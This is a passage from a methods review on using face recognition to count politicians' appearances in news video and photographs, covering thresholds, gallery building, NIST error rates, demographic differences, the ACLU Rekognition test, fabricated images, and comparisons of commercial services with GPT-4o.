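With a threshold of 0.4, the software labels the first face Candidate A. The second face is also closer to A than to B, but its distance from A, 0.56, is above the threshold, so the software labels it "unknown". Raising the threshold to 0.6 would make the software label the second face Candidate A too, while lowering it to 0.1 would make it reject both faces and miss a true appearance.

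Researchers can set the threshold by testing pairs of photographs for which they know the answer. Müller-Budack and colleagues used 6,000 pairs, half of them showing the same person. They used nine-tenths of the pairs to find the threshold that gave the most correct answers, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this ten times. The best threshold corresponded to a cosine distance of about 0.24. When they later used the same network to compare each new face with the average of a politician's photographs instead of a single photograph, the best threshold was stricter, at about 0.17. A threshold copied from another project can therefore be wrong even if both projects use the same network.

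### Building a gallery without other people's faces

Many researchers build a gallery by searching the web for a politician's name, so some of the faces they collect belong to other people. Lisena and colleagues downloaded about 50 images per person and also had to remove drawings, sculptures and faces seen from the side.

Müller-Budack and colleagues collected up to 100 images per politician from Google and labelled 1,100 of the faces by hand, covering 20 politicians. A third of the labelled faces belonged to someone other than the politician searched for. The researchers tried two ways of removing those faces. The first kept only faces close to the average of all the faces the search returned for that politician. The second kept only faces close to one photograph that a person had picked.

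| Faces kept for the gallery | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces from the search | 0.669 | 1.000 | 0.802 |
| Faces close to the average | 0.993 | 0.449 | 0.618 |
| Faces close to a hand-picked photograph | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.949 |

Filtering by the average removed nearly all the wrong faces but also more than half of the right ones, because the wrong faces had distorted the average. Using one hand-picked photograph per politician worked much better, and choosing 20 photographs for 20 politicians takes very little work compared with labelling a collection.

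A wrong face in the gallery can cause many errors. If the software looks for the single nearest photograph and Joe Biden's gallery contains a picture of Donald Trump, the software will label as Biden any new picture of Trump that most resembles that one. Averaging a politician's photographs weakens the effect, but in a gallery of three, one wrong face still makes up a third of the average. Girbau and colleagues' system adds every face it detects in a politician's reference picture to that politician's gallery, so its users should choose pictures that show only that person.

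The person's age in the reference photographs can also matter. Lisena and colleagues searched for "Elizabeth II 1960" to recognise the Queen in old newsreels, because the web has pictures of her from many decades. For Charles de Gaulle, photographs from 1940 and 1960 gave similar enough embeddings to share a gallery. A study of a politician with a long career should check whether the reference photographs come from the right period.

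Hong and colleagues improved their galleries by adding faces from the news footage. For people with less than about 50 hours of screen time, they began with pictures from Google, listed the most similar faces in the footage, and picked out the correct ones by eye. They added these to the examples and searched again, until the nearest remaining faces all belonged to other people. The gallery then includes faces with the lighting, angles and picture quality of the collection, but people who appear often require more checking by hand.

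### How well the system worked on television

Girbau and colleagues sampled one frame per second and added a step that uses the continuity of video. Their software grouped similar faces from the same programme. A group might contain one person's face throughout a shot. The software matched each face in the group to the nearest person in the gallery, or to "unknown" if nobody was close enough. If at least 70% of the faces matched the same person, it gave that person's name to the whole group. Otherwise, it labelled the whole group "unknown". For example, if eight of ten faces matched Ted Cruz, the software labelled all ten as Cruz, including the two where he had perhaps turned his head. If only six matched him, it labelled all ten "unknown".

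| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cable news (CNN, Fox News, MSNBC) | 1.0 | 0.79 | 0.885 |
| Japanese news (NHK News 7, Hodo Station) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.815 |

The US precision is perfect because of how Girbau and colleagues scored the test. Hong and colleagues had labelled only one face in each of the 4,346 US frames, and Girbau and colleagues ignored the software's results for the other faces. If the software found the labelled politician but also wrongly gave Cruz's name to a man in the background, the second result did not count as an error. Precision could fall only if the software gave the labelled person another target's name, which almost never happened.

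In the Japanese test, people had marked every target politician in 19,823 frames. The test counted every name the software gave, including names it gave to bystanders, and about 15% were wrong. This figure is the better guide to precision, because a researcher with an unlabelled collection cannot set aside the bystanders beforehand.

The contrast between the two tests suggests that software mistakes strangers for politicians far more often than it mistakes one politician for another. Lisena and colleagues found the same pattern in their system's errors.

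As expected, raising the share of votes needed to win increased precision and lowered recall. On NHK, precision was 0.74 and recall was 0.85 at a requirement of 10%, compared with 0.90 and 0.62 at 99%. The F1 score stayed within about 0.01 of 0.82 between 50% and 80%, so the choice of 70% did not matter much. A researcher more concerned about wrong names than missed appearances could reasonably choose a higher figure.

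### Small faces

Accuracy fell sharply when faces were very small. The Japanese results, by the size of the face, were:

| Width of the face in pixels | F1 on the two Japanese programmes |
|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0.11 and 0.43 |
| 16–32 | 0.71 and 0.73 |
| 32–64 | 0.81 and 0.84 |
| 64–96 | 0.96 and 0.98 |
| Over 128 | 1.0 and 1.0 |

The smallest labelled face in the US test was 34 pixels across, so the US figures say nothing about very small faces.

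The Japanese video measured only 352 by 240 pixels, and a typical news photograph is several times larger. A politician in the second row of a group would be a blur in that video but might be easy to recognise in a photograph. Thumbnails lack this advantage, and enlarging them cannot restore the lost detail, so researchers should download the largest size a site offers.

Heavy compression also destroys detail. Hurtik and Sochor saved 112-pixel portraits as JPEG files and measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. It was 0.25% for 1,024-byte files and 33.4% for 512-byte files. Most news pictures use far more data per face than these files did, but a background face in a thumbnail may not.

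Missing small faces can bias a comparison between politicians. In Lisena and colleagues' test on French newsreels from 1945 to 1969, overall recall was 0.59, but only 0.38 for Nikita Khrushchev and 0.23 for Vyacheslav Molotov. Both Soviet politicians mostly appeared in groups or in very short close-ups. The test included only 13 shots of each, so their exact recall figures are uncertain. Still, a historian who relied on the software's counts would have underestimated how often French newsreels showed Soviet leaders compared with Western ones.

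Newer networks have not solved the problem of recognizing low-resolution faces. *FaceMoE* (2026), a method designed for such faces, raised the share of correct first guesses on TinyFace, a collection of very small faces, by about 2.3 percentage points.

### Results for single pictures

A news photograph has no neighbouring frames, so the voting step cannot help. Girbau and colleagues also ran their system without grouping faces across frames, and those results are a better guide to how it would perform on still photographs.

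| Programme or channel | F1 with grouping | F1 without grouping |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.902 | 0.827 |
| Fox News | 0.889 | 0.830 |
| MSNBC | 0.865 | 0.797 |
| NHK News 7 | 0.825 | 0.791 |
| Hodo Station | 0.804 | 0.722 |

On CNN, the fall came entirely from recall, which dropped from 0.82 to 0.70. On the Japanese programmes, precision also fell, to 0.80 and 0.78, so at least one name in five was wrong.

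Faces should usually be easier to match in news photographs than in single frames of video. Editors tend to choose pictures in which the main subject is sharp and visible, whereas frames taken every second will include blinks, turned heads and motion blur. But a photographer may deliberately shoot a candidate from behind or in profile, and a photograph has no later frame that might show the face better. The figures without grouping are therefore a cautious starting point for a study of photographs.

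### Trained classifiers

Hong and colleagues relied mainly on Amazon's celebrity recognition service, and trained their own classifiers for people whom the service missed or often got wrong. A classifier learns to tell a person apart from others by training on many examples of both. Girbau and colleagues' method only measures distances to a few photographs, so adding a candidate who enters the race late takes a few minutes and no new training.

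That convenience reduces accuracy. In Girbau and colleagues' closest comparison, which used the older version of FaceNet and no grouping across frames, their method had an F1 of 0.660, compared with 0.768 for Hong and colleagues' method. With the newer network and grouping across frames, Girbau and colleagues' full system reached 0.885. The comparison is approximate because Girbau and colleagues calculated the 0.768 from results for individual people. It implies a recall of 0.64, while Hong and colleagues' own estimates were above 0.7 for most politicians.

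Classifiers also have trouble when some faces belong to none of the people they are meant to recognise. In *Reconocimiento facial en informativos televisivos mediante redes convolucionales profundas*, Asensi-González and Herrera trained several classifiers to recognise six politicians on Spanish television news. The best one was right 94.2% of the time when every face belonged to one of the six. When they added an "unknown" category of many other people, accuracy fell to 89.2%. The classifier labelled 97% of those people as unknown, but it also gave that label to about one in eight pictures of Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez.

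Face recognition can produce many false matches when the list of possible names is very long. In Hong and colleagues' footage, Amazon's service named 162,307 different people. The researchers estimated that about half of the names with five to ten hours of screen time belonged to "doppelgangers", famous people who never appeared but resembled someone who did. Many were foreign musicians, athletes and actors. The share was 4% or less among names with more than ten hours, so the study counted only those people. A short gallery of candidates avoids most of these false names.

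Precision also varied between politicians. In samples of about 100 faces each, the software was correct for every face it labelled Joe Biden, 91% of those it labelled Donald Trump, 89% for Hillary Clinton and 72% for George W. Bush.

### Two estimates of Trump's lead over Cruz

Both studies measured how much time candidates spent on screen during the 2016 campaign, and they got different answers.

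| Comparison | Hong and colleagues | Girbau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trump to Cruz | 2.6 (January to May 2016) | 1.5 (February to early June 2016) |
| Clinton to Sanders | 0.8 (January to May 2016) | 1.3 (April 2015 to early June 2016) |
| Trump to Clinton | 1.9 (January 2016 to election day) | 1.1 (June 2016 to election day) |

Different dates probably explain much of the gap in the last two rows. Girbau and colleagues' count for Clinton and Sanders includes most of 2015, when Sanders was less well known. Their count for Trump and Clinton leaves out the Republican primaries, when Trump was on television very often.

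The dates for Trump and Cruz are much closer, so the difference needs another explanation. Girbau and colleagues suggest that earlier work may have exaggerated the attention Trump received. But Hong and colleagues' totals of 342 hours for Trump and 130 for Cruz come from nearly everything the three channels broadcast, while Girbau and colleagues used a random sample of programmes. Their software counted Trump 13,688 times and Cruz 9,306 times in that sample. At one frame per second, that is less than four hours of Trump and about two and a half of Cruz, so a few long interviews with Cruz could have changed the ratio considerably.

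The methods could also account for some of the gap. Amazon's service often missed Trump, so Hong and colleagues trained their own classifier for him, and for Clinton and Sanders to keep those comparisons consistent. They kept Amazon's labels for Cruz, so their ratio of Trump to Cruz compares results from two systems with different error rates. But the known errors are too small to explain the gap. If 9% of Trump's 342 hours showed other people, and the classifier had missed none of his appearances, the ratio would still be 2.4. For total time on cable news, 2.6 is the better estimate.

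## Error rates and what they mean for a collection of news photographs

Face recognition software can make two kinds of mistake when it compares two photographs. A false match is when it labels two different people as the same person, and a false non-match, or miss, is when it labels two photographs of one person as different people. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that result in a false match, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that result in a miss.

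Both rates depend on the threshold. Girbau and colleagues' system measures distance and accepts a match below the threshold, but many commercial systems give a similarity score and accept a match at or above it. Suppose four pairs of photographs that each show the same person have similarity scores of 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, and four pairs that each show different people score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60. With a threshold of 0.50, the software accepts all the same-person pairs and one different-person pair, so the false match rate is 25% and the false non-match rate is zero. With a threshold of 0.65, it rejects all the different-person pairs but misses one same-person pair, so the false match rate is zero and the false non-match rate is 25%. No threshold gets all eight pairs right, because one different-person pair scores 0.60 and one same-person pair scores only 0.55.

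NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that similarity scores are not probabilities, and that the right threshold depends on the developer, the algorithm and often the version. A score of 0.80, for example, does not mean an 80% chance that the match is correct. A researcher who updates the software halfway through a project needs to set the threshold again.

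### From one comparison to a search

The false match rate describes a single comparison, but a search compares each face with everyone in the gallery. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is FMR, the chance of avoiding one is 1 − FMR. The chance of avoiding one in all N comparisons is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one false match is:

1 − (1 − FMR)^N

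NIST calls the share of such searches that wrongly return a name the false positive identification rate. When this rate is small, it is about N × FMR, so doubling the gallery roughly doubles the number of strangers labeled as candidates. With 50 candidates and a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the software will label about one stranger in 200 as a candidate.

Fewer strangers get a wrong name than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes that a face's resemblance to one candidate is independent of its resemblance to the others. But a blurred face of a grey-haired man in a suit may resemble several male candidates at once, so false matches are concentrated on the same few faces.

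The formula also gives only a range when a gallery holds several photographs of each person. If a gallery holds 15 photographs of each of 50 candidates and the software compares a face with every one, it makes 750 comparisons instead of 50. Since photographs of the same person look alike, the true error rate lies between the results for N = 50 and N = 750. The formula fails for search software that does not compare faces one at a time. According to NIST, some algorithms keep the rate of false positives roughly constant as the gallery grows.

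### A worked example

Suppose a collection contains 100,000 faces, of which 5,000 belong to 50 candidates. Suppose the software also has a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and misses 5% of the candidates' appearances.

1. The software correctly labels 95% of the 5,000 candidate faces, which is 4,750.
2. The other 95,000 faces belong to people outside the gallery. The chance that one of them gets a candidate's name is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50, or 0.00499, which gives about 474 false labels.
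3. Precision is 4,750 out of 5,224, or 91%.

Precision is lower for candidates who appear less often. If strangers are equally likely to resemble any of the candidates, each candidate gets about 9.5 false labels, however often the candidate really appears. A candidate with 10 true appearances gets 9.5 correct labels and 9.5 wrong ones, so precision is only 50%.

| | False match rate of 1 in 10,000 | False match rate of 1 in 100,000 |
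|---|---|---|
| False labels in the collection | 474 | 47 |
| Overall precision | 91% | 99% |
| Precision for a candidate with 10 appearances | 50% | 91% |
| Precision for a candidate with 1,000 appearances | 99% | 99.9% |

These errors make coverage look more equal than it was. At the higher false match rate, the candidate with 1,000 appearances gets about 960 labels and the one with 10 appearances gets 19. The true ratio of appearances is 100 to 1, but the ratio of labels is about 50 to 1, or 91 to 1 at the lower false match rate. A study of whether the press ignores minor candidates would therefore understate the gap in coverage.

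The second column keeps the miss rate at 5%, although a stricter threshold would raise it. Even if misses doubled to 10%, precision for the minor candidate would still be about 90%. For most studies of coverage, the gain in precision is worth the extra misses, as long as they affect all the candidates about equally.

Gallery size matters just as much. If the researcher added 450 more politicians to the gallery who never appear in the collection, false labels at the higher rate would rise to about 4,600, and overall precision would fall to 51%.

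The example leaves out cases where one candidate is mistaken for another, which would add about 25 wrong labels at most. It also counts every stranger as a new person, whereas news photographs repeatedly show the same aides, bodyguards and spouses. If an aide who appears in 300 pictures resembles a candidate, most of those pictures could get the wrong name. The average number of errors across many collections would stay the same, but any one collection could have many fewer or many more than the formula suggests.

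Checking by eye takes little work where it matters most. A researcher would need to look at only 19 pictures to correct the labels for the candidate with 10 appearances, though this would not recover any appearances that were missed.

### NIST's results for portraits and border photographs

Developers submit their algorithms to NIST, which tests them on photographs that the developers cannot see. NIST updates its results throughout the year. *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a page by Neurotechnology, a company that takes part in the tests, gives the verification results as of 19 October 2026. NIST's summary table had one algorithm from each of 451 developers.

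| Photographs compared | False match rate | Best miss rate | Median miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots taken at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa portrait and border photograph | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with head angles at least 45 degrees apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
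| Border photograph and kiosk photograph | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

For good portraits, the choice of software hardly matters, since even the median algorithm misses fewer than 1 in 100. The choice matters more as the photographs get worse. When the head angles differ by 45 degrees or more, the median algorithm misses 16 times as often as the best one. The kiosk photographs, taken without an operator, often show people looking down or partly out of the frame, and even the best algorithm misses about 1 in 30.

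NIST tests one-to-many searches separately. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported in July that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC failed to find 0.15% of the people in the gallery, at a threshold that let only 1 in 1,000 searches for people outside the gallery return a name. The tests have continued, and IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm was among the top performers in the latest round.

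None of the six verification tests uses press photographs. People in mugshots, visa portraits and border photographs face the camera because an official has asked them to, but a candidate in a news photograph may be shouting, looking at a voter or standing behind a row of microphones.

### NIST's results for press photographs

NIST has tested face recognition on press photographs. *The 2017 IARPA Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC)* (Grother, Ngan and colleagues, 2017) describes a competition that NIST ran for a US intelligence research agency. One part used 141,331 face images of 3,548 adults, mostly from pictures by professional photographers. Focus and exposure were good, but some people were in profile, hands or hair covered some faces, and websites had resized and compressed the files.

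At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the best of 16 entries missed 22% of the true matches. In the worked example above, software with those error rates would produce about 4,600 false labels and 3,900 correct ones. The test also made false matches less likely by pairing strangers at random, because software can easily tell a young woman from an old man. NIST's current verification tests compare only people of the same sex.

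The technology improved quickly after that. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) reports NIST's tests of algorithms from late 2018, including searches with "wild" images, a set of 2.5 million pictures by photojournalists and amateurs. The results for eight leading algorithms were:

| Share of searches that missed the right person | Wild images | Mugshots |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold, right person not ranked first | 3.3–8.8% | 0.3–1.1% |
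| Threshold that lets 1 in 100 strangers match someone | 30.6–38.1% | 0.4–2.8% |

The algorithms usually ranked the right person first, even in photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions, but often with a low score. A strict score threshold rejected those correct matches along with the wrong ones.

The 30% to 38% figure is probably too pessimistic for a study of candidates, because a large gallery needs a much stricter threshold than a small one. If 1 in 100 strangers can be wrongly matched to someone in the gallery, the formula above allows a false match rate of about 1 in 5,000 for a gallery of 50 people, but only 1 in 100 million for a gallery of a million. A study with 50 candidates could therefore use a looser threshold and keep many of the correct matches that NIST's threshold rejected.

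The 5% miss rate in the worked example is therefore plausible for good commercial software from 2018 or later, but too optimistic for many research systems. Girbau and colleagues' system missed 30% of the labelled faces in single frames from CNN. With that miss rate and a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, precision for the candidate with 10 appearances would fall from 50% to 42%.

NIST's one-to-many tests no longer included press photographs by 2021. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) lists six types of image, all from police or immigration settings. Today's algorithms almost certainly do better on press photographs than those of 2018, but NIST's current figures do not show by how much. The results for turned heads and kiosk images are the closest substitutes, and they suggest that the best software would miss few clearly visible candidates, while a mediocre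 algorithm could miss many more.

### Errors differ between groups of people

A single false match rate is an average over many kinds of people. In December 2019, NIST published a study of how error rates vary with sex, age and origin. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, the study covered nearly 200 algorithms and more than 18 million photographs of over 8 million people, and most algorithms were more accurate for some groups than others. False match rates were generally higher for women, people from East Asia and Africa, the old and the very young. Some algorithms from Asian developers were exceptions, as were some one-to-many algorithms.

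The differences remained in NIST's December 2025 update. NIST searched for people in about 728,000 border photographs of adults born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia or East Asia. With one algorithm, about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women who were not in the gallery wrongly returned another East Asian woman. The equivalent figure for Eastern European men was about 1 in 1,300.

Part of that gap arises because the gallery contained more than five times as many East Asian women as Eastern European men, which created more chances of a false match. Dividing by the number of people in each group still leaves a difference of about 15 times. Differences between groups also depend heavily on the algorithm. The estimated false match rate for West African women was about 4 times higher than for Eastern European women with one algorithm and 60 times higher with another.

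NIST found these differences in false positive rates even in clear, frontal portraits, so better photographs do not solve the problem. It attributes the differences to training data that lacks diversity and to developers who did not train their algorithms to equalise false positives. Differences in miss rates are much smaller, and photography can cause them. An underexposed picture loses more detail in dark skin, and a camera set too low for a tall person captures the face at an angle.

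Unequal false match rates distort comparisons between candidates, whether or not they are also unfair. Suppose two candidates in the worked example each appear 100 times, and the system falsely matches the first to 1 in 10,000 of the 95,000 other faces and the second to 1 in 1,000. The first gets about 105 labels and the second about 190, so the second seems to have received nearly twice as much coverage.

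The number of false labels also depends on who else appears in the collection. In NIST's tests, algorithms were roughly 10 to 100 times less likely to confuse people from different demographic groups than people from the same group. If a candidate is an East Asian woman, most of the pictures falsely labeled with her name will therefore show other East Asian women. There may be almost no such errors in a collection that shows few East Asian women, but many in coverage of a community event or a foreign summit.

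NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the most false positives. A researcher can also check a sample of labels for each candidate separately, as Hong and colleagues did. Their software was much less precise for George W. Bush than for Joe Biden, though both are white men, so separate checks are useful even when the candidates belong to the same demographic group.

### The ACLU's test on members of Congress

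In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, ran the best-known test of face recognition on politicians. It wanted to show the danger of police using Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image service. The ACLU built a gallery of 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs and searched it with official photographs of every member of the House and Senate. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested.

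Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. Roughly one in ten members of colour was falsely matched, compared with one in 25 of the others. The numbers are small, but the pattern fits what NIST found the following year.

The ACLU used Amazon's default threshold, a similarity score of 80. Amazon replied that this was suitable for recognising everyday objects or for photographs on social media, and that police should use 99. It said its own test, with a gallery of more than 850,000 faces and a threshold of 99, found no false matches for members of Congress. Amazon did not report how many true matches Rekognition would have missed at that setting. The ACLU's test could not measure this either, because no member of Congress was meant to be in the gallery.

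Later tests gave similar results at the default setting. In 2019, the ACLU's Northern California branch repeated the experiment with California's state legislators, and Rekognition wrongly matched 26 of 120. In 2020, Comparitech, a consumer technology website, compared members of Congress with sets of 25,000 arrest photographs. It found an average of 32 false matches at a threshold of 80 and none at 95.

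The software in the ACLU's test rarely made a false match in a single comparison, but each search compared a face with 25,000 others, which gave it many chances to make one. If 28 of 535 searches return a false match from a gallery of that size, the formula gives a false match rate of about 1 in 465,000 comparisons. At that rate, searching the 100,000 news faces for 50 candidates would produce only about 10 false labels.

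That estimate comes from clear portraits, so it cannot be assumed to hold for a newspaper archive. Amazon has also updated Rekognition since 2018, so the 28 matches and the threshold of 80 do not describe how the service performs now. The experiment still shows why a study should report its threshold and the size of its gallery.

### Ageing, lookalikes and relatives

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, gave three main reasons why even accurate algorithms missed people at strict thresholds: poor image quality, ageing and lookalikes. Lookalikes cause misses indirectly, because their high scores force the operator to choose a stricter threshold, which rejects some true matches.

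To measure ageing, NIST took the earliest mugshot of each of 3.1 million adults and searched for them with 10.3 million later ones. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* gives these miss rates at a threshold that let 1 in 1,000 strangers match someone:

| Algorithm (2018) | Photographs up to 2 years apart | Photographs 14 to 18 years apart |
|---|---|---|
| NEC | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Microsoft | 2.7% | 25.9% |
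| Cogent | 5.8% | 42.1% |

The best software has since largely overcome this problem. In the October 2026 verification results, the lowest miss rate for mugshots taken at least 12 years apart was no higher than the lowest rate for mugshots in general. The median algorithm still did somewhat worse on the pairs with the long gap. In slides with results up to 2026, Patrick Grother of NIST lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk.

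Grother (2021) reports in *NIST Quality Evaluations* that most false matches happen because two people look alike, even in high-quality images. Removing blurred or dark pictures from a collection will therefore prevent only some of the wrong names.

NIST found that a photograph of one identical twin often matched the other even at strict thresholds, although the algorithms correctly rejected matches between many fraternal twins, mostly those of different sexes. Joaquin Castro, a congressman from Texas, is the identical twin of Julián Castro, who sought the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. If only Julián is in the gallery, software may label pictures of both brothers with his name. If both are in it, the label depends on a small difference between their scores.

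Other relatives look less alike than twins but more alike than strangers. They are in the news more often than a random lookalike, and they often stand beside the candidate on stage. A researcher can add close relatives to the gallery under their own names, so that a photograph of a candidate's brother or daughter has a better match than the candidate. For twins, a caption is usually more reliable than the face, because the photographer may have known which twin was there.

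### Correct matches in fabricated pictures

An AI-generated picture of a candidate can produce a correct match, because face recognition does not test whether a camera recorded the face or whether the person was ever at the place shown. A better imitation is likely to get a higher score.

Face-swapping software puts one person's face on another person's head in an existing picture or video. Some of this software uses face recognition to make the result convincing. SimSwap, a method from 2020, is trained to bring the ArcFace embedding of the swapped face closer to an embedding of the person it is supposed to show. Because such training aims for a strong match, a strong match with the candidate doesn't show whose body is in the picture.

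In October 2025, a few days before Ireland's presidential election, a Facebook video appeared to show the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was withdrawing. It imitated a bulletin from the public broadcaster RTÉ and included AI-generated versions of its journalists. Connolly said the video was fake and that she was still running. Facebook's owner, Meta, removed it, and Connolly won the election.

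Because that video was made to look like Connolly, a face recognition system with her in its gallery would probably have matched a clear frame to her, even though she never made the announcement. A fact-checker who took the match as confirmation that the video was real would have made the deception more convincing. A low score would not have shown that the video was fake, since genuine photographs also get low scores when a face is small or turned away.

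Fabricated pictures can enter a collection from reliable outlets too, because news sites often illustrate reports about a fake with an image from it. A study of how the press portrays candidates could then wrongly attribute a generated smile or frown to an editor's choice of photograph. The text can correct the face recognition result in these cases, because the caption or headline will usually identify the image as fake.

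A journalist can check whether a picture is authentic by looking for the earliest copy, asking the photographer or agency for the original, and comparing the picture with others of the same event. Metadata may also help, because the IPTC standard has a field for an image's digital source, with a value for pictures made by generative AI. However, most news images lose their metadata before publication, and someone who wants to deceive can leave the field empty, so a missing AI label is not evidence that a picture is real.

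## Commercial face services and multimodal models

Researchers can run face recognition software on their own computers or pay a company to run it for them. With a hosted service, their program sends the company a picture over the internet and receives a result. This saves the work of installing and training a model, but the company decides who may use the service and when to change it or shut it down. The same is true of GPT-4o and other hosted multimodal models, which are general-purpose AI systems that take pictures and text and answer in text.

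### What a hosted service takes in and returns

| Function | What the customer sends | What the service returns |
|---|---|---|
| Face comparison (1:1) | Two pictures | A similarity score for each pair of faces |
| Face search (1:N) | One picture, to compare with a gallery the customer has already set up | The closest people in the gallery, with scores |
| Celebrity recognition | One picture | Names from the company's own list, with scores |

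Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs Rekognition. To check whether a news photograph shows a particular candidate, a researcher can send Rekognition the photograph and a portrait of the candidate. According to AWS's *Comparing faces in images*, the software compares the face in the portrait with those in the photograph. It returns the faces that reach the similarity threshold, still 80 by default, and lists the others as unmatched. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* gives a limit of 15 faces in the news photograph, so the software could miss a candidate in a crowd.

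Each match also has a "confidence" number, which is the software's estimate of how likely the marked area is to contain a face. One of AWS's code examples prints this number as if it were the similarity score. A researcher who copied that example would record a figure close to 100 for almost every clear face that passed the threshold, even if the match was weak.

Users of celebrity recognition don't need to supply a portrait, because the company has already built a gallery of known faces. In an example from Microsoft's *Domain-specific content detection*, the software receives a photograph of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and returns his name, the position of his face and a confidence of 0.999999.

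The drawback is that the company also chooses who is in the gallery. AWS's *Celebrity recognition compared to face search* puts Rekognition's list at well over 100,000 people, including politicians. Microsoft's list has about a million faces, based on sources such as IMDb, Wikipedia and LinkedIn, and the company warns that its software may not recognise every regional celebrity. A president is almost certainly on both lists, but a candidate for a state legislature may be on neither. AWS also removes celebrities from its list at their request. If a candidate is not on the list, the results will look as if the press never published a picture of them. Researchers can check for missing candidates before they start by sending the service an official portrait of every candidate.

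The software may also misidentify strangers as celebrities. An Amazon spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that the celebrity model is "optimized to return celebrity matches", which may help explain the many famous lookalikes in Hong and colleagues' results. AWS recommends that people check the pictures the software picks out whenever accuracy matters. For a study of a fixed set of candidates, searching the researcher's own gallery usually makes more sense.

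### Hosted services in a newsroom and a research project

In 2018, *The New York Times* described a tool called Who The Hill, which helps its reporters recognise members of Congress. A reporter sends a photograph by text message and receives the most likely name. The tool uses Rekognition, which the ACLU tested on members of Congress that year. The task suits face recognition because the gallery needs to cover only a few hundred people and the reporter can compare the photograph with the suggested member's official portrait before publishing.

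A research project has too many pictures to check each one this way. Bhargava and Kornhauser (2018), in *The Power of Pictures in the 2016 US Election*, looked for Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in images from stories by six news outlets between July and October 2016. The stories contained 219,367 images. The researchers discarded logos, duplicates, small pictures and other files unlikely to show a usable face, which left 24,279.

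Microsoft's celebrity recognition, the first service tried, identified Clinton's official Senate portrait only as a "woman". Microsoft's Face service was then trained with 45 pictures of Clinton and 47 of Trump. It found 703 faces of Clinton and 1,003 of Trump, and the whole process cost about $50.

In these counts, Trump has 43% more appearances than Clinton, but Bhargava and Kornhauser reported no error rate for the names. If the software made no false matches but found 90% of Trump's appearances and only 70% of Clinton's, Trump's true lead would be about 11%.

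### Who may use the services now

In June 2022, Microsoft announced that customers would need its approval to use face recognition. Existing customers had a year to apply, and those without approval lost access on 30 June 2023. Microsoft now accepts only customers who work directly with its account teams, and each must choose from a list of permitted uses. The list for companies includes finding a face in a media or entertainment video archive, and the list for public bodies includes identifying people in public media archives. Neither list includes academic research or collections of still news photographs, so a broadcaster probably has a better chance of approval than a political scientist.

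Anyone can still use Microsoft's face detection, but according to *What is the Azure Face service?*, the company has withdrawn its emotion estimates and restricted its smile estimates. These changes matter for studies of how favourably the press portrays candidates. Peng and another researcher, Levi Boxell, both used Microsoft's service to study news pictures from the 2016 campaign.

Google has gone further and stopped naming people through Cloud Vision. Google Cloud's *Celebrity recognition* describes a feature for media and entertainment companies and approved partners, who could use it only on professionally photographed content. Google Cloud shut the feature down on 16 September 2025, but Cloud Vision can still detect faces and objects. Google's separate video service lost celebrity recognition the same day, and the whole service will close on 14 September 2027, according to Google Cloud's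 *Video Intelligence API Deprecations*. Google recommends that customers move to Gemini, its family of multimodal models.

Rekognition is much easier to get because it requires only an AWS account. AWS does not let police use its face matching in criminal investigations. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*, new customers have been unable to use Rekognition's bulk image analysis feature since 30 April 2026, but the change does not affect face comparison or celebrity recognition. A new customer with a large collection can still write a program that sends the pictures one by one.

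Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii, also offers face detection and recognition. Achmann-Denkler and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Haim and Jungblut used Face++ to compare how politicians in 28 countries depicted themselves with how the news portrayed them.

### GPT-4o and FaceNet512 on German campaign pictures

Achmann-Denkler and colleagues tested whether a multimodal model could replace specialised face recognition. They collected 1,424 Instagram stories and 547 posts from the 2021 German campaign, and took the first frame of each video. The comparison covered 1,140 stories and 708 images from posts, in which their software had detected at least one face each. Human annotators had labelled the candidates' faces.

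With FaceNet512, the researchers counted a picture as showing the party's leading candidate if any face in it matched that candidate's gallery. They also sent the same pictures to GPT-4o with the candidate's name and party, and asked whether the candidate was clearly visible. The allowed answers were yes, no and unsure.

They summarised the results with the macro F1 score. To calculate it, they worked out a separate F1 for each of the five candidates and for pictures without the candidate, then averaged the six. GPT-4o scored 0.89 on stories and 0.91 on posts, compared with 0.74 and 0.87 for FaceNet512. The results for stories were:

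| Candidate | True appearances | FaceNet512 precision | FaceNet512 recall | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annalena Baerbock (Greens) | 118 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Armin Laschet (CDU) | 221 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Christian Lindner (FDP) | 61 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Markus Söder (CSU) | 68 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
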